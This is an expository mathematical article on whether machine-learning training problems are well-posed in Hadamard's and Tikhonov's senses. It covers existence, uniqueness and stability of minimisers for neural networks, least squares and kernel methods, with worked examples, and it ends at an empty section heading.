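# Well-posedness of machine learning problems: whether a best model exists, is unique and is stable

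## What it means for a problem to be well-posed

A mathematical problem is well-posed if it has a solution, if it has only one, and if the solution changes continuously with the data of the problem. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. The conditions are named after the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who arrived at them in the early twentieth century while studying the equations of physics, but they also apply outside physics. For example, training a neural network is the problem of adjusting the network's numbers to make its errors on a set of labeled examples as small as possible. Here the conditions concern whether a best network exists, whether there is only one, and how much it changes when someone corrects a label. Neural network training often fails at least one of them.

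All three failures occur in the equation ax = b, where the pair (a, b) is the data and x is the unknown. When a is not zero, the only solution is x = b/a. When a = 0 and b = 1, there is no solution, and when both are zero, every number is a solution. Near (0, 0), the solution is also unstable. For any nonzero t, however small, the data (t, t) give x = 1 and the data (t, −t) give x = −1, so nearly identical data can have solutions that differ by 2.

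The third condition, stability, is defined using a distance between sets of data and a distance between solutions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Ill-posed problems* defines a problem as stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any two sets of data closer than δ have solutions closer than ε. Under this definition the same δ must work for all data, whereas ordinary continuity lets δ depend on the data. Neither version limits how much errors in the data can grow in the solution. For example, the equation ax = b with a fixed at 0.001 is well-posed but ill-conditioned, because its solution, x = 1000b, is continuous in b but magnifies every error in b a thousandfold.

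### Hadamard's argument from physics

Hadamard introduced the idea of well-posedness in a short 1902 paper on partial differential equations and their physical meaning. Such an equation relates the rates of change of an unknown function in several directions, and it has many solutions unless further conditions are added. In Cauchy's problem, these conditions are the function's values on a surface and its rate of change across that surface. Alessandrini, Rondi and colleagues (2009), in *The stability for the Cauchy problem for elliptic equations*, note that the 1902 paper used Cauchy's problem for Laplace's equation as its first example of a problem that is not well-posed. Hadamard gave the worked example of instability in his lectures on Cauchy's problem, published in 1923.

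Historians do not fully agree on how much of the definition is Hadamard's own. Perchik (2005), in *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge*, finds only existence and uniqueness in Hadamard's formal definition, and credits Richard Courant and David Hilbert with the first clear statement of all three conditions. But Hadamard had already discussed the idea behind the third condition, stability, in *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (1915), delivered in New York in 1911. He asked what makes a problem "correctly set" and began with linear algebra, where a system with as many equations as unknowns normally has exactly one solution. He then turned to stability and responded to opponents of his view.

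A theorem of Cauchy and Sofya Kovalevskaya guarantees exactly one solution near the surface, for a wide class of equations, if the data are analytic. Data are analytic if a convergent power series represents them around every point. Hadamard argued that this condition matters, because an approximation to the data need not give an approximation to the solution. Some mathematicians had thought the condition harmless because Karl Weierstrass had shown that polynomials, which are analytic, approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But analytic data can converge to data for which Laplace's equation has no solution. If small changes in the data always produced small changes in the solution, the solutions for the analytic data would also converge, and their limit would be a solution for the data that have none. Small changes in the data must therefore be able to produce large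 changes in the solution. Hadamard thought that a calculation whose results are "utterly changed by an infinitesimal error in starting" could have no meaning in applications, since no one measures data without error.

Hadamard also argued that problems arising from physics seemed to be well-posed. The wave equation, u_tt = u_xx, governs small motions of a gas, for which it is natural to prescribe positions and speeds at time zero. This is Cauchy's problem, and it is well-posed for the wave equation. Changing one sign gives Laplace's equation, u_tt + u_xx = 0, for which Cauchy's problem is ill-posed. But Laplace's equation describes states of equilibrium, such as a steady temperature, and Hadamard observed that physical questions about equilibrium instead prescribe values around the whole boundary of a region. This is Dirichlet's problem, which has exactly one solution.

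### The example for Laplace's equation

Let u be a function of two variables with u_xx + u_yy = 0 in the half plane y > 0. On the line y = 0 set u = 0 and u_y = sin(nx)/n, where n is a whole number. The solution is

u(x, y) = sin(nx) sinh(ny)/n²,

where sinh t = (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/2. To check it, differentiate. Two derivatives in x multiply u by −n² and two derivatives in y multiply it by n², so they cancel. On the line y = 0 the factor sinh(ny) vanishes, and u_y = sin(nx) cosh(ny)/n reduces to sin(nx)/n because cosh 0 = 1.

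As n grows the data shrink towards zero, and zero data have the solution u = 0. The solutions do not follow.

| n | Largest value of u_y on y = 0 | Largest value of u on y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 110 |
| 20 | 0.05 | about 606,000 |

Raising n from 10 to 20 halves the data but multiplies the solution by about 5,500. Closer to the line, the solution also becomes large, but only at larger n. At y = 0.1, its largest value is 0.009 for n = 20 and about 6,065 for n = 200.

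The instability remains even if we require the derivatives of the data to be small too. The data sin(nx)/n fail this requirement because their slopes have size 1, but Alessandrini and colleagues also list the choice u_y = e^(−√n) sin(nx), which meets it. Each further derivative multiplies the size of these data by n, and e^(−√n) shrinks faster than any power of n grows, so the data and all their derivatives tend to zero. The solution contains e^(−√n) sinh(ny)/n, which still grows without limit for every y > 0. In both cases a solution exists and is unique, but it is not stable.

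### Tikhonov's restriction to a compact set

Hadamard's view discouraged work on ill-posed problems for decades, although it conflicted with practice from the start. Alessandrini and colleagues point out that in those same years prospectors were beginning to explore the ground with electric currents, a method that involves solving Cauchy's problem for Laplace's equation. That problem is ill-posed, as are many others that infer a cause from its measured effects. Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, explains why stability is the hardest of the three conditions to restore. Enlarging or reducing the set of candidate solutions will often secure existence and uniqueness, but stability requires a different definition of closeness, which measurement errors usually rule out. Knowing something about the solution beforehand helps.

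In *On the Stability of Inverse Problems* (1943), the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov started from a method geophysicists used in practice. They computed the fields of many possible underground structures and kept one whose field came close to the observations. This method is sound only if structures with nearly equal fields are themselves nearly equal. Tikhonov proved that this follows from uniqueness alone when the set of admissible structures is compact. A set is compact if every sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member.

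If a continuous map A on a compact set is one-to-one, its inverse is continuous. To prove this, let A(z_k) converge to A(z₀), and suppose that infinitely many of the z_k stay at least some distance ε > 0 from z₀. By compactness, a subsequence of these converges to a member z′ of the set, which also lies at least ε from z₀. By continuity, A(z′) = A(z₀), so z′ = z₀ because A is one-to-one, which is a contradiction. Hence z_k converges to z₀, and the inverse of A is continuous.

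Tikhonov applied the theorem to the problem of determining a buried body of uniform density from its gravitational potential at the ground surface. Each admissible body had to lie inside a given bounded region and be star-shaped about its centre of gravity, so that one distance in each direction describes its surface. The same limit on how steeply that distance could vary with direction applied to every body. P. S. Novikov had already proved that no two such bodies produce the same potential, so stability followed. Without the bounded region or the limit on steepness, stability fails. For instance, thin spikes can change a body's shape by a fixed amount while their mass, and so their effect on the distant field, shrinks to zero.

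Mathematicians now call a problem conditionally well-posed, or well-posed in Tikhonov's sense, if the exact data have a unique solution in a given compact set. The engineering encyclopedia Thermopedia describes compact sets as sufficiently "thin", and its examples include increasing functions, convex functions and families of functions with finitely many bounded parameters. Measured data may not exactly fit any member of the set. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the usual remedy is to accept the member whose predicted data are closest to the measured data. This turns the equation into a minimisation problem, and compactness guarantees that a closest member exists.

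Prior knowledge also limits the instability in Hadamard's own example. Suppose the data are u_y = A sin(nx) and we know that u stays between −1 and 1 up to the height y = 1. The solution is (A/n) sin(nx) sinh(ny), so A can be at most n/sinh n. At y = 1/2, the solution is then at most sinh(n/2)/sinh n, which is 0.0067 for n = 10 and 0.000045 for n = 20. The solution therefore shrinks with the data at y = 1/2, but it can still reach 1 at y = 1.

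A somewhat stronger bound, on the slopes of u, gives stability up to the top edge, but only weakly. Alessandrini and colleagues used the same sine functions to show that the error there can fall no faster than one over the logarithm of the data's precision. Halving the error may therefore require improving the data from one part in a thousand to one part in a million. Hadamard eventually changed his view, and his 1964 treatise acknowledged Carlo Pucci's 1955 result that continuous dependence returns once a bound on the solution is known.

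### When a minimiser exists

Training a model means minimising a function f that assigns a number, the loss, to each candidate. The infimum of f is its greatest lower bound. For f(x) = e⁻ˣ on the real line, the infimum is 0, because the values get arbitrarily close to 0 but never go below it. A minimiser is a point where f equals its infimum. The function (x − 3)² has the minimiser 3, while e⁻ˣ has none because it never equals 0.

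A minimising sequence is a sequence of candidates whose loss tends to the infimum. Every function has one, even if it has no minimiser. For e⁻ˣ, the sequence x = 1, 2, 3, … is minimising because the loss tends to the infimum, 0, although the candidates themselves do not converge. A training run that keeps improving may be following a minimising sequence.

A set is closed if it contains the limits of all convergent sequences of its members. The interval from 0 to 1 is closed if it includes both endpoints, but not if it leaves out 0, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to 0. In a space of finite dimension, where a point is a list of p numbers, the compact sets are exactly those that are closed and bounded. The interval with its endpoints is compact, while the half-line x ≥ 0 is closed but not compact, since 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence. In spaces of functions, a closed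 and bounded set may not be compact. If we measure the distance between two functions on the interval from 0 to 2π by the square root of the integral of their squared difference, the functions sin x, sin 2x, sin 3x, … all have the same size, but any two are √(2π), about 2.5, apart, so no subsequence converges.

A function is coercive if it tends to infinity whenever the norm of its argument does. On the plane, x² + y² is coercive. The function (xy − 1)² is not, because it equals 0 on the whole curve y = 1/x, which extends to infinity.

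By the basic existence theorem, a continuous coercive function f on a finite-dimensional space has a minimiser. To prove this, pick any point x₀. If x₀ is a minimiser, the proof is done. Otherwise, take a minimising sequence, whose losses eventually fall below f(x₀). Because f is coercive, it exceeds f(x₀) everywhere beyond some distance r from the origin, so the sequence eventually stays in the closed ball of radius r. This ball is compact, so a subsequence converges to some point x*. By continuity, f(x*) is the limit of the losses, which is the infimum, so x* is a minimiser.

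The same argument works on any non-empty closed subset of the space. The distance to a fixed point is continuous and coercive, so every such subset has a member nearest to that point. If the subset is also compact, continuity alone is enough.

None of the hypotheses is idle:

- Without coercivity, e⁻ˣ is a counterexample.
- Without continuity, let f(x) = |x| except that f(0) = 1. The infimum is 0 and no point attains it.
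- Without finite dimension, take infinite sequences x whose squares have a finite sum ‖x‖², and let f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)² + x₁²/1 + x₂²/2 + x₃²/3 + …. This function is continuous and coercive. The sequence with a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere has loss 1/k, so the infimum is 0. But a loss of 0 would require every entry to vanish and ‖x‖ to equal 1.

### Networks, losses and images

A feedforward network computes a function in layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix and adds a fixed list of numbers. Every layer except the last then applies a nonlinear function σ, the activation, to each number separately. With one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, the formula is

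f_θ(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The weights θ are all the entries of W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂, although many authors use "weights" only for the entries of the matrices and call the entries of b₁ and b₂ biases. The architecture consists of the number of layers, their sizes and the activation, and it stays the same during training. Two activations are common in the theory. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh t = (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ), rises smoothly from −1 to 1 without reaching either.

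A network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output has seven weights. One choice of these weights gives the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), a ramp that is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. On the training inputs 0, 1 and 2, it predicts 0, 1 and 1.

For a model with one output, the target values in a training set form the label vector, a point in a space with one dimension per example. The squared loss is the sum of the squared differences between predictions and labels. The ramp has loss 0 if the label vector is (0, 1, 1) and loss 1 if it is (0, 1, 2). Some authors divide the sum by the number of examples, which does not change the minimisers.

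The realisation map sends the weights θ to the function f_θ. It is continuous for both activations, meaning that the prediction at any given input varies continuously with the weights. The image of the network is the set of all functions f_θ that one architecture can produce or, on a given training set, the set of all vectors of predictions it can produce. For the straight-line model wx + b on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the prediction vectors are (b, w + b, 2w + b), which fill a plane in three-dimensional space. The squared loss is the squared distance from the label vector to a point of the image, so a best network is one whose predictions lie nearest to the labels.

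The squared loss of a network is a continuous function on a finite-dimensional space, but it is not coercive if the network has a hidden layer. When the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it do not affect the output, so they can grow without limit while the loss stays constant. The existence theorem therefore does not apply unless the loss is changed, for instance by adding a penalty on the weights. A minimiser may still exist, as it does for (xy − 1)², but proving this requires studying the image of the network and, above all, determining whether it is closed.

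## Saying what counts as the solution, the data and a small change

Hadamard's conditions refer to a solution, to data and to small changes in both. The solution and the data are clear for an equation such as ax = b, but for a training problem someone has to define them. The same network with the same training examples can be stable under one definition and unstable under another.

### Weights, function, predictions or loss

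A network with one hidden ReLU unit and no bias terms computes f(x) = a ReLU(wx). On the training inputs −1 and 1, its predictions are (0, aw) if w is positive and (a|w|, 0) if w is negative. The possible predictions therefore form the two coordinate axes, and the best predictions are the point on either axis nearest to the label vector. This point is (1.01, 0) for the labels (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) for the labels (1, 1.01). Moving the label vector by about 0.014 therefore moves the best predictions by about 1.43.

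The smallest loss is 1 in both cases. For labels (y₁, y₂) it is the smaller of y₁² and y₂², which is continuous in the labels. The smallest loss is continuous for any other network too, even when no best network exists, because it is the square of the distance from the labels to the image. If p is a point of the image, then |y′ − p| ≤ |y′ − y| + |y − p|. Taking the infimum over p shows that this distance grows by at most |y′ − y| when the labels change from y to y′.

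The problem is least well-posed when the weights count as the solution. For the labels (1.01, 1), every pair of weights with w negative and a|w| = 1.01 is optimal, although all these pairs compute the same function, 1.01 ReLU(−x).

| What we call the solution | Unique for labels (1.01, 1)? | Free of jumps near (1, 1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | yes | yes |
| Predictions on the training inputs | yes | no |
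| Function | yes | no |
| Weights | no | no |

In *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, Christof (2020) proved that such jumps in the best predictions are unavoidable for a large class of networks whenever some label vectors are not realisable.

### Labels, inputs or the whole sample

If only the labels vary, the image stays fixed, and training is the problem of finding its nearest point to the labels. Changing an input can change the image. Fitting the model wx to a single example with nonzero input ε and label y means solving εw = y, which is the equation ax = b again. The best weight, y/ε, is continuous in the label, but when the label is 1, changing the input from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the weight from 100 to −100.

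A third option is to treat the whole sample as one object. Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, represent n examples by a probability distribution that puts weight 1/n on each. They use a distance under which two samples are close if they differ by small errors in many examples or by large errors in a small fraction of them. Replacing one training example then changes the sample by at most 1/n in this distance, however far the new example is from the old one.

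The sample mean, which is the best constant prediction under the squared loss, is stable or unstable depending on how we measure a change in the data. With n fixed, moving one label by t moves the mean by t/n, so the mean is continuous in the label vector. But if n labels all equal 0 and we change one of them to n, the mean goes from 0 to 1, while the total variation distance between the two samples' distributions is only 1/n. This distance shrinks to 0 as n grows, but the mean still moves by 1, so the mean is not continuous in total variation distance.

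Support vector machines choose a function from a fixed space by minimising the average loss plus λ times the function's squared norm, where λ is a positive number. Hable and Christmann proved that, for a fixed λ, a convex loss of limited slope and mild conditions on the space, the chosen function exists, is unique and depends continuously on the distribution. This robustness disappears if λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This is a problem because every proof known to Hable and Christmann that these methods eventually reach the lowest possible risk, whatever the distribution, uses a λ that shrinks in this way.

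### Distances between functions

The uniform distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values. The L^p distance is the p-th root of the integral of the gap raised to the power p. The Euclidean distance between prediction vectors depends only on the functions' values at the training inputs.

Three ReLU units can produce a triangular spike with height 1 and base width 2/n. Adding this spike to a function changes it by 1 in the uniform distance and by √(2/(3n)) in L², which is about 0.033 for n = 600. If no training input lies under the spike, the Euclidean distance between the two functions' predictions on the training inputs is 0. As n grows, the altered functions converge to the original one in L² but not uniformly.

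*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) allows the integral in the L² distance to weight some inputs more than others. If the points −1, 0 and 2 have equal weight and all other inputs have none, a function is a list of three numbers and the L² distance is the Euclidean one. The paper's theorem on best approximation therefore covers both finite training sets and target functions on an interval. It applies to networks with continuous, non-polynomial activations whose image cannot approximate every target, and to Lᵖ distances with p strictly between 1 and infinity. For such a network, either some target has no best approximation in the closure of the image, or every rule for choosing one is discontinuous somewhere near the zero target. Christof and Kowalczyk call the problem ill-posed in both cases, although existence fails in the first and stability in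 the second.

### Tikhonov's definition for minimisation

Training algorithms work only with the loss, so it matters whether a candidate with nearly the lowest loss must be near the minimiser. Tikhonov made this a requirement in the 1960s, calling a minimisation problem well-posed if it has exactly one minimiser and every minimising sequence converges to it.

The function f(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴) has exactly one minimiser but fails the second requirement. It equals 0 at x = 0 and is positive everywhere else. It rises to 1/2 at x = 1 and then falls, with f(10) about 0.01 and f(100) about 0.0001. Since f(n) tends to 0, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … is minimising, but it tends to infinity. Because f(1/x) = f(x), the points 0.1 and 10 have the same loss. Any positive tolerance on the loss admits points arbitrarily far from 0.

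An algorithm can follow such a sequence. Chen, Hoang and Long (2023), in *A New Notion of Tykhonov Well-Posedness for Optimization Problems*, applied Newton's method to the similar function x²e⁻ˣ, whose only minimiser is also 0. Each step fits a parabola to the function at the current point and jumps to where the parabola is flat. From x = 0.6 the first jump lands at 21.6, where the function is about 0.0000002, and every later step moves further right. From x = −100, which is much further from the minimiser, the method converges to 0.

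Massimo Furi and Alfonso Vignoli found a test for well-posedness in Tikhonov's sense that does not use sequences. Ioffe and Lucchetti (2005) state it in *Generic Well-Posedness in Minimization Problems* for functions on a complete metric space, a setting that includes continuous functions of finitely many weights. The problem is well-posed exactly when the diameter of the set of points with loss within ε of the infimum shrinks to 0 with ε. This diameter is 2√ε for x², but it is infinite for x²/(1 + x⁴) at every positive ε.

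If the loss has a unique minimiser, either of two conditions ensures that every minimising sequence converges to it. The first is that the candidates form a compact set and the loss is continuous, which is enough by the same compactness argument as Tikhonov's 1943 theorem. The second is that the loss is convex and the space has finite dimension. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. On any small sphere around the unique minimiser, a convex loss exceeds its minimum by at least some positive amount, and by convexity it does so by at least as much everywhere outside the sphere. A minimising sequence must therefore end up inside the sphere.

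In infinite dimensions, even when a convex loss has a unique minimiser, points whose loss approaches the minimum need not approach the minimiser. *Genericity of well-posed vector optimization problems* (Rocca, 2021) gives the example x₁² + x₂²/4 + x₃²/9 + …, defined on infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum. Its only minimiser is the zero sequence. For each n, the sequence with √n in place n and zeros elsewhere has loss n/n² = 1/n. As n grows, this loss approaches the minimum of zero, but the sequence's norm, √n, grows without limit.

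### Constraints that hold only approximately

Many algorithms handle a constraint by adding a penalty for violating it, and their intermediate results usually violate it slightly. Evgeny Levitin and Boris Polyak adapted Tikhonov's definition to allow for this. In their version, a minimising sequence may leave the set of allowed points if its distance to that set tends to 0 and its loss tends to the constrained minimum. The problem is well-posed if it has exactly one minimiser and every such sequence converges to it.

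The Levitin–Polyak version is stricter than Tikhonov's. For example, minimising f(x, y) = x²(1 − xy)² over the line y = 0 is well-posed in Tikhonov's sense, because f equals x² on the line and the minimiser is (0, 0). But the points (n, 1/n) are only 1/n from the line and f is 0 at each of them, so they meet the Levitin–Polyak conditions, yet they diverge to infinity. Adding a penalty c|y| does not help, because for any fixed c the penalty at these points is only c/n, which tends to 0.

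Dolgopolik proved in *Exact penalty functions and global saddle points of augmented Lagrangians* (2025) that the two versions agree when the set of allowed points is bounded and the function is uniformly continuous on bounded sets. The example meets the second condition but not the first, because the line is unbounded.

### Moving the objective

Hadamard's version for minimisation requires f to have a unique minimiser x*, and requires the minimisers of other functions to converge to x* as those functions converge to f. *Generic Well-Posedness in Some Classes of Optimization Problems* (Revalski, 1987) showed that this is equivalent to Tikhonov's version if f is continuous and bounded below and convergence of functions is measured in the uniform distance.

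To prove one direction, suppose f is well-posed in Tikhonov's sense with minimiser x*, and let x minimise a function g that differs from f by at most δ everywhere. Then f(x) ≤ g(x) + δ ≤ g(x*) + δ ≤ f(x*) + 2δ. As δ tends to 0, the minimisers of the perturbed functions form a minimising sequence for f, so they converge to x*.

The function x²/(1 + x⁴) illustrates the other direction. Subtracting a triangular bump of height 0.02, centred at 10 and reaching from 9 to 11, makes the function slightly negative at 10. It stays nonnegative outside the bump, so its minimiser now lies between 9 and 11. A change of at most 0.02 has moved the minimiser from 0 to about 10, and a smaller bump further out can move it further.

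But the uniform distance is too demanding for most training problems. When a label changes from 0 to δ, the squared loss changes from w² to (w − δ)². The difference, δ² − 2δw, is unbounded in w, so the uniform distance between the two losses is infinite for any nonzero δ. It is more suitable to require that the losses be uniformly close on every bounded set of weights, but Tikhonov's condition does not guarantee stability under this weaker requirement. For example, let g_n be x² with a narrow dip at x = n that reaches down to −1. On any bounded set, g_n equals x² once n is large enough, but its minimiser is near n rather than near 0. To rule this out, we need to know that the minimisers stay bounded.

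Ioffe and Lucchetti list continuity of the optimal value, "value Hadamard" well-posedness, as a separate condition from the requirement that near-minimisers of nearby problems converge to the minimiser. The one-unit network above satisfies the value condition for all labels, even though its best predictions jump.

Revalski also proved that, in a precise topological sense, most minimisation problems are well-posed. An arbitrarily small change can make an ill-posed problem well-posed. If x* minimises f, then minimising f(x) + a|x − x*| is well-posed in Tikhonov's sense for every a > 0, because any point where this sum is within ε of its minimum lies within ε/a of x*. We can conclude little about networks from this, because Revalski points out that what holds for most problems in a class may fail in a subclass, and changing a network's training labels never adds a term like a|x − x*|. For example,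 the network a ReLU(wx), where a and w are now the weights, has infinitely many optimal weights for every label vector.

### Problems with many minimisers

Dolgopolik distinguishes two extensions of Tikhonov's definition to problems with many minimisers. The weaker one requires the distance from every minimising sequence to the set of minimisers to tend to 0. The stronger one requires every minimising sequence to have a subsequence that converges to a minimiser. They agree exactly when the set of minimisers is compact. The function (xy − 1)² satisfies only the weaker one, because points where the function is nearly minimal are close to its curve of minimisers, but a minimising sequence can follow that curve to infinity.

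*A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* (Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat, 2026) instead extends Hadamard's version, for convex losses on a Hilbert space (a complete space with an inner product, such as ordinary p-dimensional space). Its solution map sends a dataset to the set of all minimisers for that dataset. The map is upper semicontinuous at a dataset D if, whenever datasets D_n converge to D and minimisers u_n for D_n converge to some u, this u is a minimiser for D. The training problem is well-posed at D if the set of minimisers is non-empty and closed and the map is upper semicontinuous there. It is strongly well-posed if the set is also bounded.

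Upper semicontinuity allows the set of minimisers to shrink suddenly. For example, the loss (u₁ + u₂ − 1)² has a line of minimisers. Adding δ(u₁ − u₂)² for any positive δ leaves only the point (1/2, 1/2), but upper semicontinuity still holds because that point is on the line.

Their main theorem rests on two hypotheses besides the existence of minimisers. The first is that the losses L_n for the datasets D_n converge to the loss L for D in the sense of Umberto Mosco. This involves weak convergence, which means that the inner product with every fixed element converges. In finite dimension it is the same as ordinary convergence. In infinite dimension it is weaker: the functions sin x, sin 2x, sin 3x, … converge weakly to 0, although their size never changes. Mosco convergence has two parts:

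- If u_n converges weakly to u, then L(u) is at most the lower limit of L_n(u_n).
- Every u is the ordinary limit of some sequence u_n for which the upper limit of L_n(u_n) is at most L(u).

The second hypothesis is that a single ball contains all the minimisers of every L_n with n large enough. Under these hypotheses, the solution map is upper semicontinuous and the minimum values m_n of L_n converge to the minimum value m of L.

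To prove it, choose a minimiser u_n of each L_n. Since the u_n are bounded, a subsequence converges weakly to some u, and we can choose it so that its values m_n tend to their lower limit. The first part of Mosco convergence then gives L(u) ≤ lim inf m_n. Now take a minimiser u* of L. By the second part, some sequence v_n converges to u* with lim sup L_n(v_n) ≤ m, and since m_n ≤ L_n(v_n), it follows that lim sup m_n ≤ m. Hence

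m ≤ L(u) ≤ lim inf m_n ≤ lim sup m_n ≤ m,

and all these numbers are equal. So m_n converges to m, and u is a minimiser of L. The same argument applies to any convergent subsequence of minimisers, which gives upper semicontinuity.

Bounja and colleagues also bound the error. Suppose that, within the ball, L is at least m + (μ/2)d² at distance d from its nearest minimiser, and L_n differs from L by at most δ. Then every minimiser of L_n lies within √(4δ/μ) of a minimiser of L. With μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this distance is at most 0.2.

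### A minimiser that runs off to infinity

Their example for the boundedness hypothesis is L_ε(x) = ½(εx − 1)². This is half the squared loss of the linear model above, with training input ε, label 1 and weight x.

| ε | Minimiser | Minimum value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | every x | ½ |

For each fixed x, L_ε(x) tends to ½ as ε tends to 0. Mosco convergence also holds because εx_ε tends to 0 along any convergent sequence x_ε. Only boundedness fails, and the minimum value jumps from 0 to ½.

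If we allow only x between −R and R, the minimiser is R once ε is below 1/R. The minimum value is then ½(εR − 1)², which tends to ½ as ε tends to 0. At ε = 0 every point of the interval is a minimiser. Upper semicontinuity holds because R is one of them, but Bounja and colleagues call this case degenerate because the limiting loss is flat.

In infinite dimensions, the minimum value can jump in the limit without Mosco convergence, even if the minimisers stay bounded. For example, let L_n(u) = ½(u_n − 1)² on infinite sequences u with norm at most 1. The entries of any fixed u tend to 0, so L_n(u) tends to ½. The minimiser of L_n has a 1 in place n and zeros elsewhere, so it has norm 1 and loss 0. The minimum value therefore again jumps from 0 to ½. The minimisers converge weakly to the zero sequence, where the limiting loss is ½, so the first part of Mosco convergence fails.

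### What the set-valued definition leaves out

Under the basic definition, minimising ½(εx − 1)² over x is well-posed at ε = 0. Every real number is a minimiser there, so the set of minimisers is non-empty and closed. The minimisers 1/ε have no limit as ε tends to 0, so they do not violate upper semicontinuity. Only the strong version of the definition excludes this example. Bounja and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition allows minimisers to go to infinity, and note that the set of minimisers is often unbounded when a model has more weights than examples.

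The definition also permits jumps between minimisers. For the network a ReLU(wx) with labels (1, 1), both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are best predictions. After a slight change in the labels, the only best prediction is close to one of these two, so the set-valued condition holds. Yet someone who trains the network to its minimum before and after correcting a label may get very different predictions, which Christof counts as instability.

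The theorem assumes that minimisers exist and covers only convex losses. The loss of a network with a hidden layer is generally not convex in the weights, and Bounja and colleagues leave that case to future work. Treating the function as the solution, instead of the weights, does not make the problem convex. The squared loss is convex in the function, but Christof and Kowalczyk proved that the closure of the set of functions a network can represent is convex only if it is the whole space.

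The proof above does not use convexity, however, and the more serious obstacle for networks is boundedness. In the network a·ReLU(wx), multiplying a by any positive number and dividing w by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the set of optimal weights is unbounded for every label vector.

The solutions are bounded again if we take the predictions as the solution and the labels as the data. A network can predict 0 on every input by setting its last layer to zero, so its best predictions p satisfy |p − y| ≤ |y| and therefore |p| ≤ 2|y|. If the network's image on the training inputs is closed, best predictions exist for every label vector. Since the distance to the image is continuous, any limit of best predictions for converging labels is a best prediction for the limiting labels. Training is then strongly well-posed in the set-valued sense, even if the best predictions jump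 as the labels change. If the image is not closed, some label vector has no best predictions.

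## Running the three checks on least squares and kernel methods

When a model's predictions are linear in its weights, we can check all three of Hadamard's conditions by direct calculation. Let w be the vector of weights and X the matrix with one row per training example and one column per weight, so that Xw is the vector of predictions. Least squares minimises ‖Xw − y‖² over w, where y is the vector of labels. Kernel methods replace w with a function chosen from a space that usually has infinite dimension.

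### Existence and uniqueness

The prediction vectors a linear model can produce on the training inputs form a subspace of a finite-dimensional space. Such a subspace is closed, so it contains a point nearest to any label vector, and a best w always exists.

The nearest point is also unique, because if two points were equally near, their midpoint would be nearer. This nearest point is the perpendicular projection of y onto the image. Projection never lengthens a vector, so when the labels change, the best predictions change by no more than the labels do. The jumps seen in the one-unit ReLU network therefore cannot occur.

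The weights may still not be unique. If w is a minimiser, then w + v is also a minimiser exactly when Xv = 0. The minimiser is therefore unique exactly when X has full column rank, meaning that Xv = 0 only for v = 0. X cannot have full column rank when there are more weights than examples.

### Singular values and sensitivity

For every matrix X with p columns, there are p perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_p whose images Xv₁, …, Xv_p are also perpendicular to each other. The lengths s₁, …, s_p of these images are the singular values of X. They are all positive exactly when X has full column rank.

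In that case let u_i = Xv_i/s_i and write w = c₁v₁ + … + c_pv_p. The loss becomes

(s₁c₁ − u₁·y)² + … + (s_pc_p − u_p·y)² + r²,

where r is the distance from y to the image. Each coefficient appears in only one term, so the minimiser has c_i = (u_i·y)/s_i. A label change of length t in the direction u_i therefore moves the weights by t/s_i, while a change perpendicular to the image does not move them at all. The sensitivity, meaning the largest possible ratio between the change in the weights and the change in the labels, is 1/s_min, the reciprocal of the smallest singular value.

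If some s_i is zero, the coefficient c_i drops out of the loss and can take any value. Setting all such coefficients to zero gives the shortest minimiser, called the minimum-norm solution. Its sensitivity to the labels is the reciprocal of the smallest nonzero singular value. This solution exists, is unique and is continuous in the labels, so choosing it makes least squares well-posed when X is fixed.

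### The example X = diag(1, δ)

Let X have the rows (1, 0) and (0, δ). The loss is (w₁ − y₁)² + (δw₂ − y₂)², and for nonzero δ the only minimiser is (y₁, y₂/δ). With δ = 0.001, changing the second label by 0.01 changes the second weight by 10, while the same change to the first label changes the first weight by only 0.01.

At δ = 0 the second weight does not affect the loss, so the minimisers form the line of all points (y₁, w₂). The minimum-norm solution is (y₁, 0). For the labels (1, 1), the minimum-norm solution changes with δ as follows:

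| δ | Minimum-norm solution | Smallest loss | Sensitivity to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 10) | 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | (1, 1000) | 0 | 1000 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| −0.001 | (1, −1000) | 0 | 1000 |

The minimum-norm solution is therefore discontinuous in X, although it is continuous in the labels for each fixed X. The low sensitivity at δ = 0 is misleading because it depends on δ being exactly zero. The discontinuity can occur even when the model fits the labels exactly for every δ. With labels (1, δ), for example, the solution is (1, 1) for all nonzero δ and (1, 0) at δ = 0.

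Small singular values often come from inputs that are nearly the same. A straight line fitted to two examples with inputs 0 and 0.001 has slope (y₂ − y₁)/0.001, so moving one label by 0.01 changes the slope by 10.

At a minimiser, the error Xw − y is perpendicular to the image of X, which gives the normal equation XᵀXw = Xᵀy. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) shows that the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of XᵀX is the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of X. If X = diag(1, 0.001), the ratio is a thousand for X and a million for XᵀX. A program that solves the normal equation directly is therefore more vulnerable to rounding errors.

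### Infinitely many unknowns

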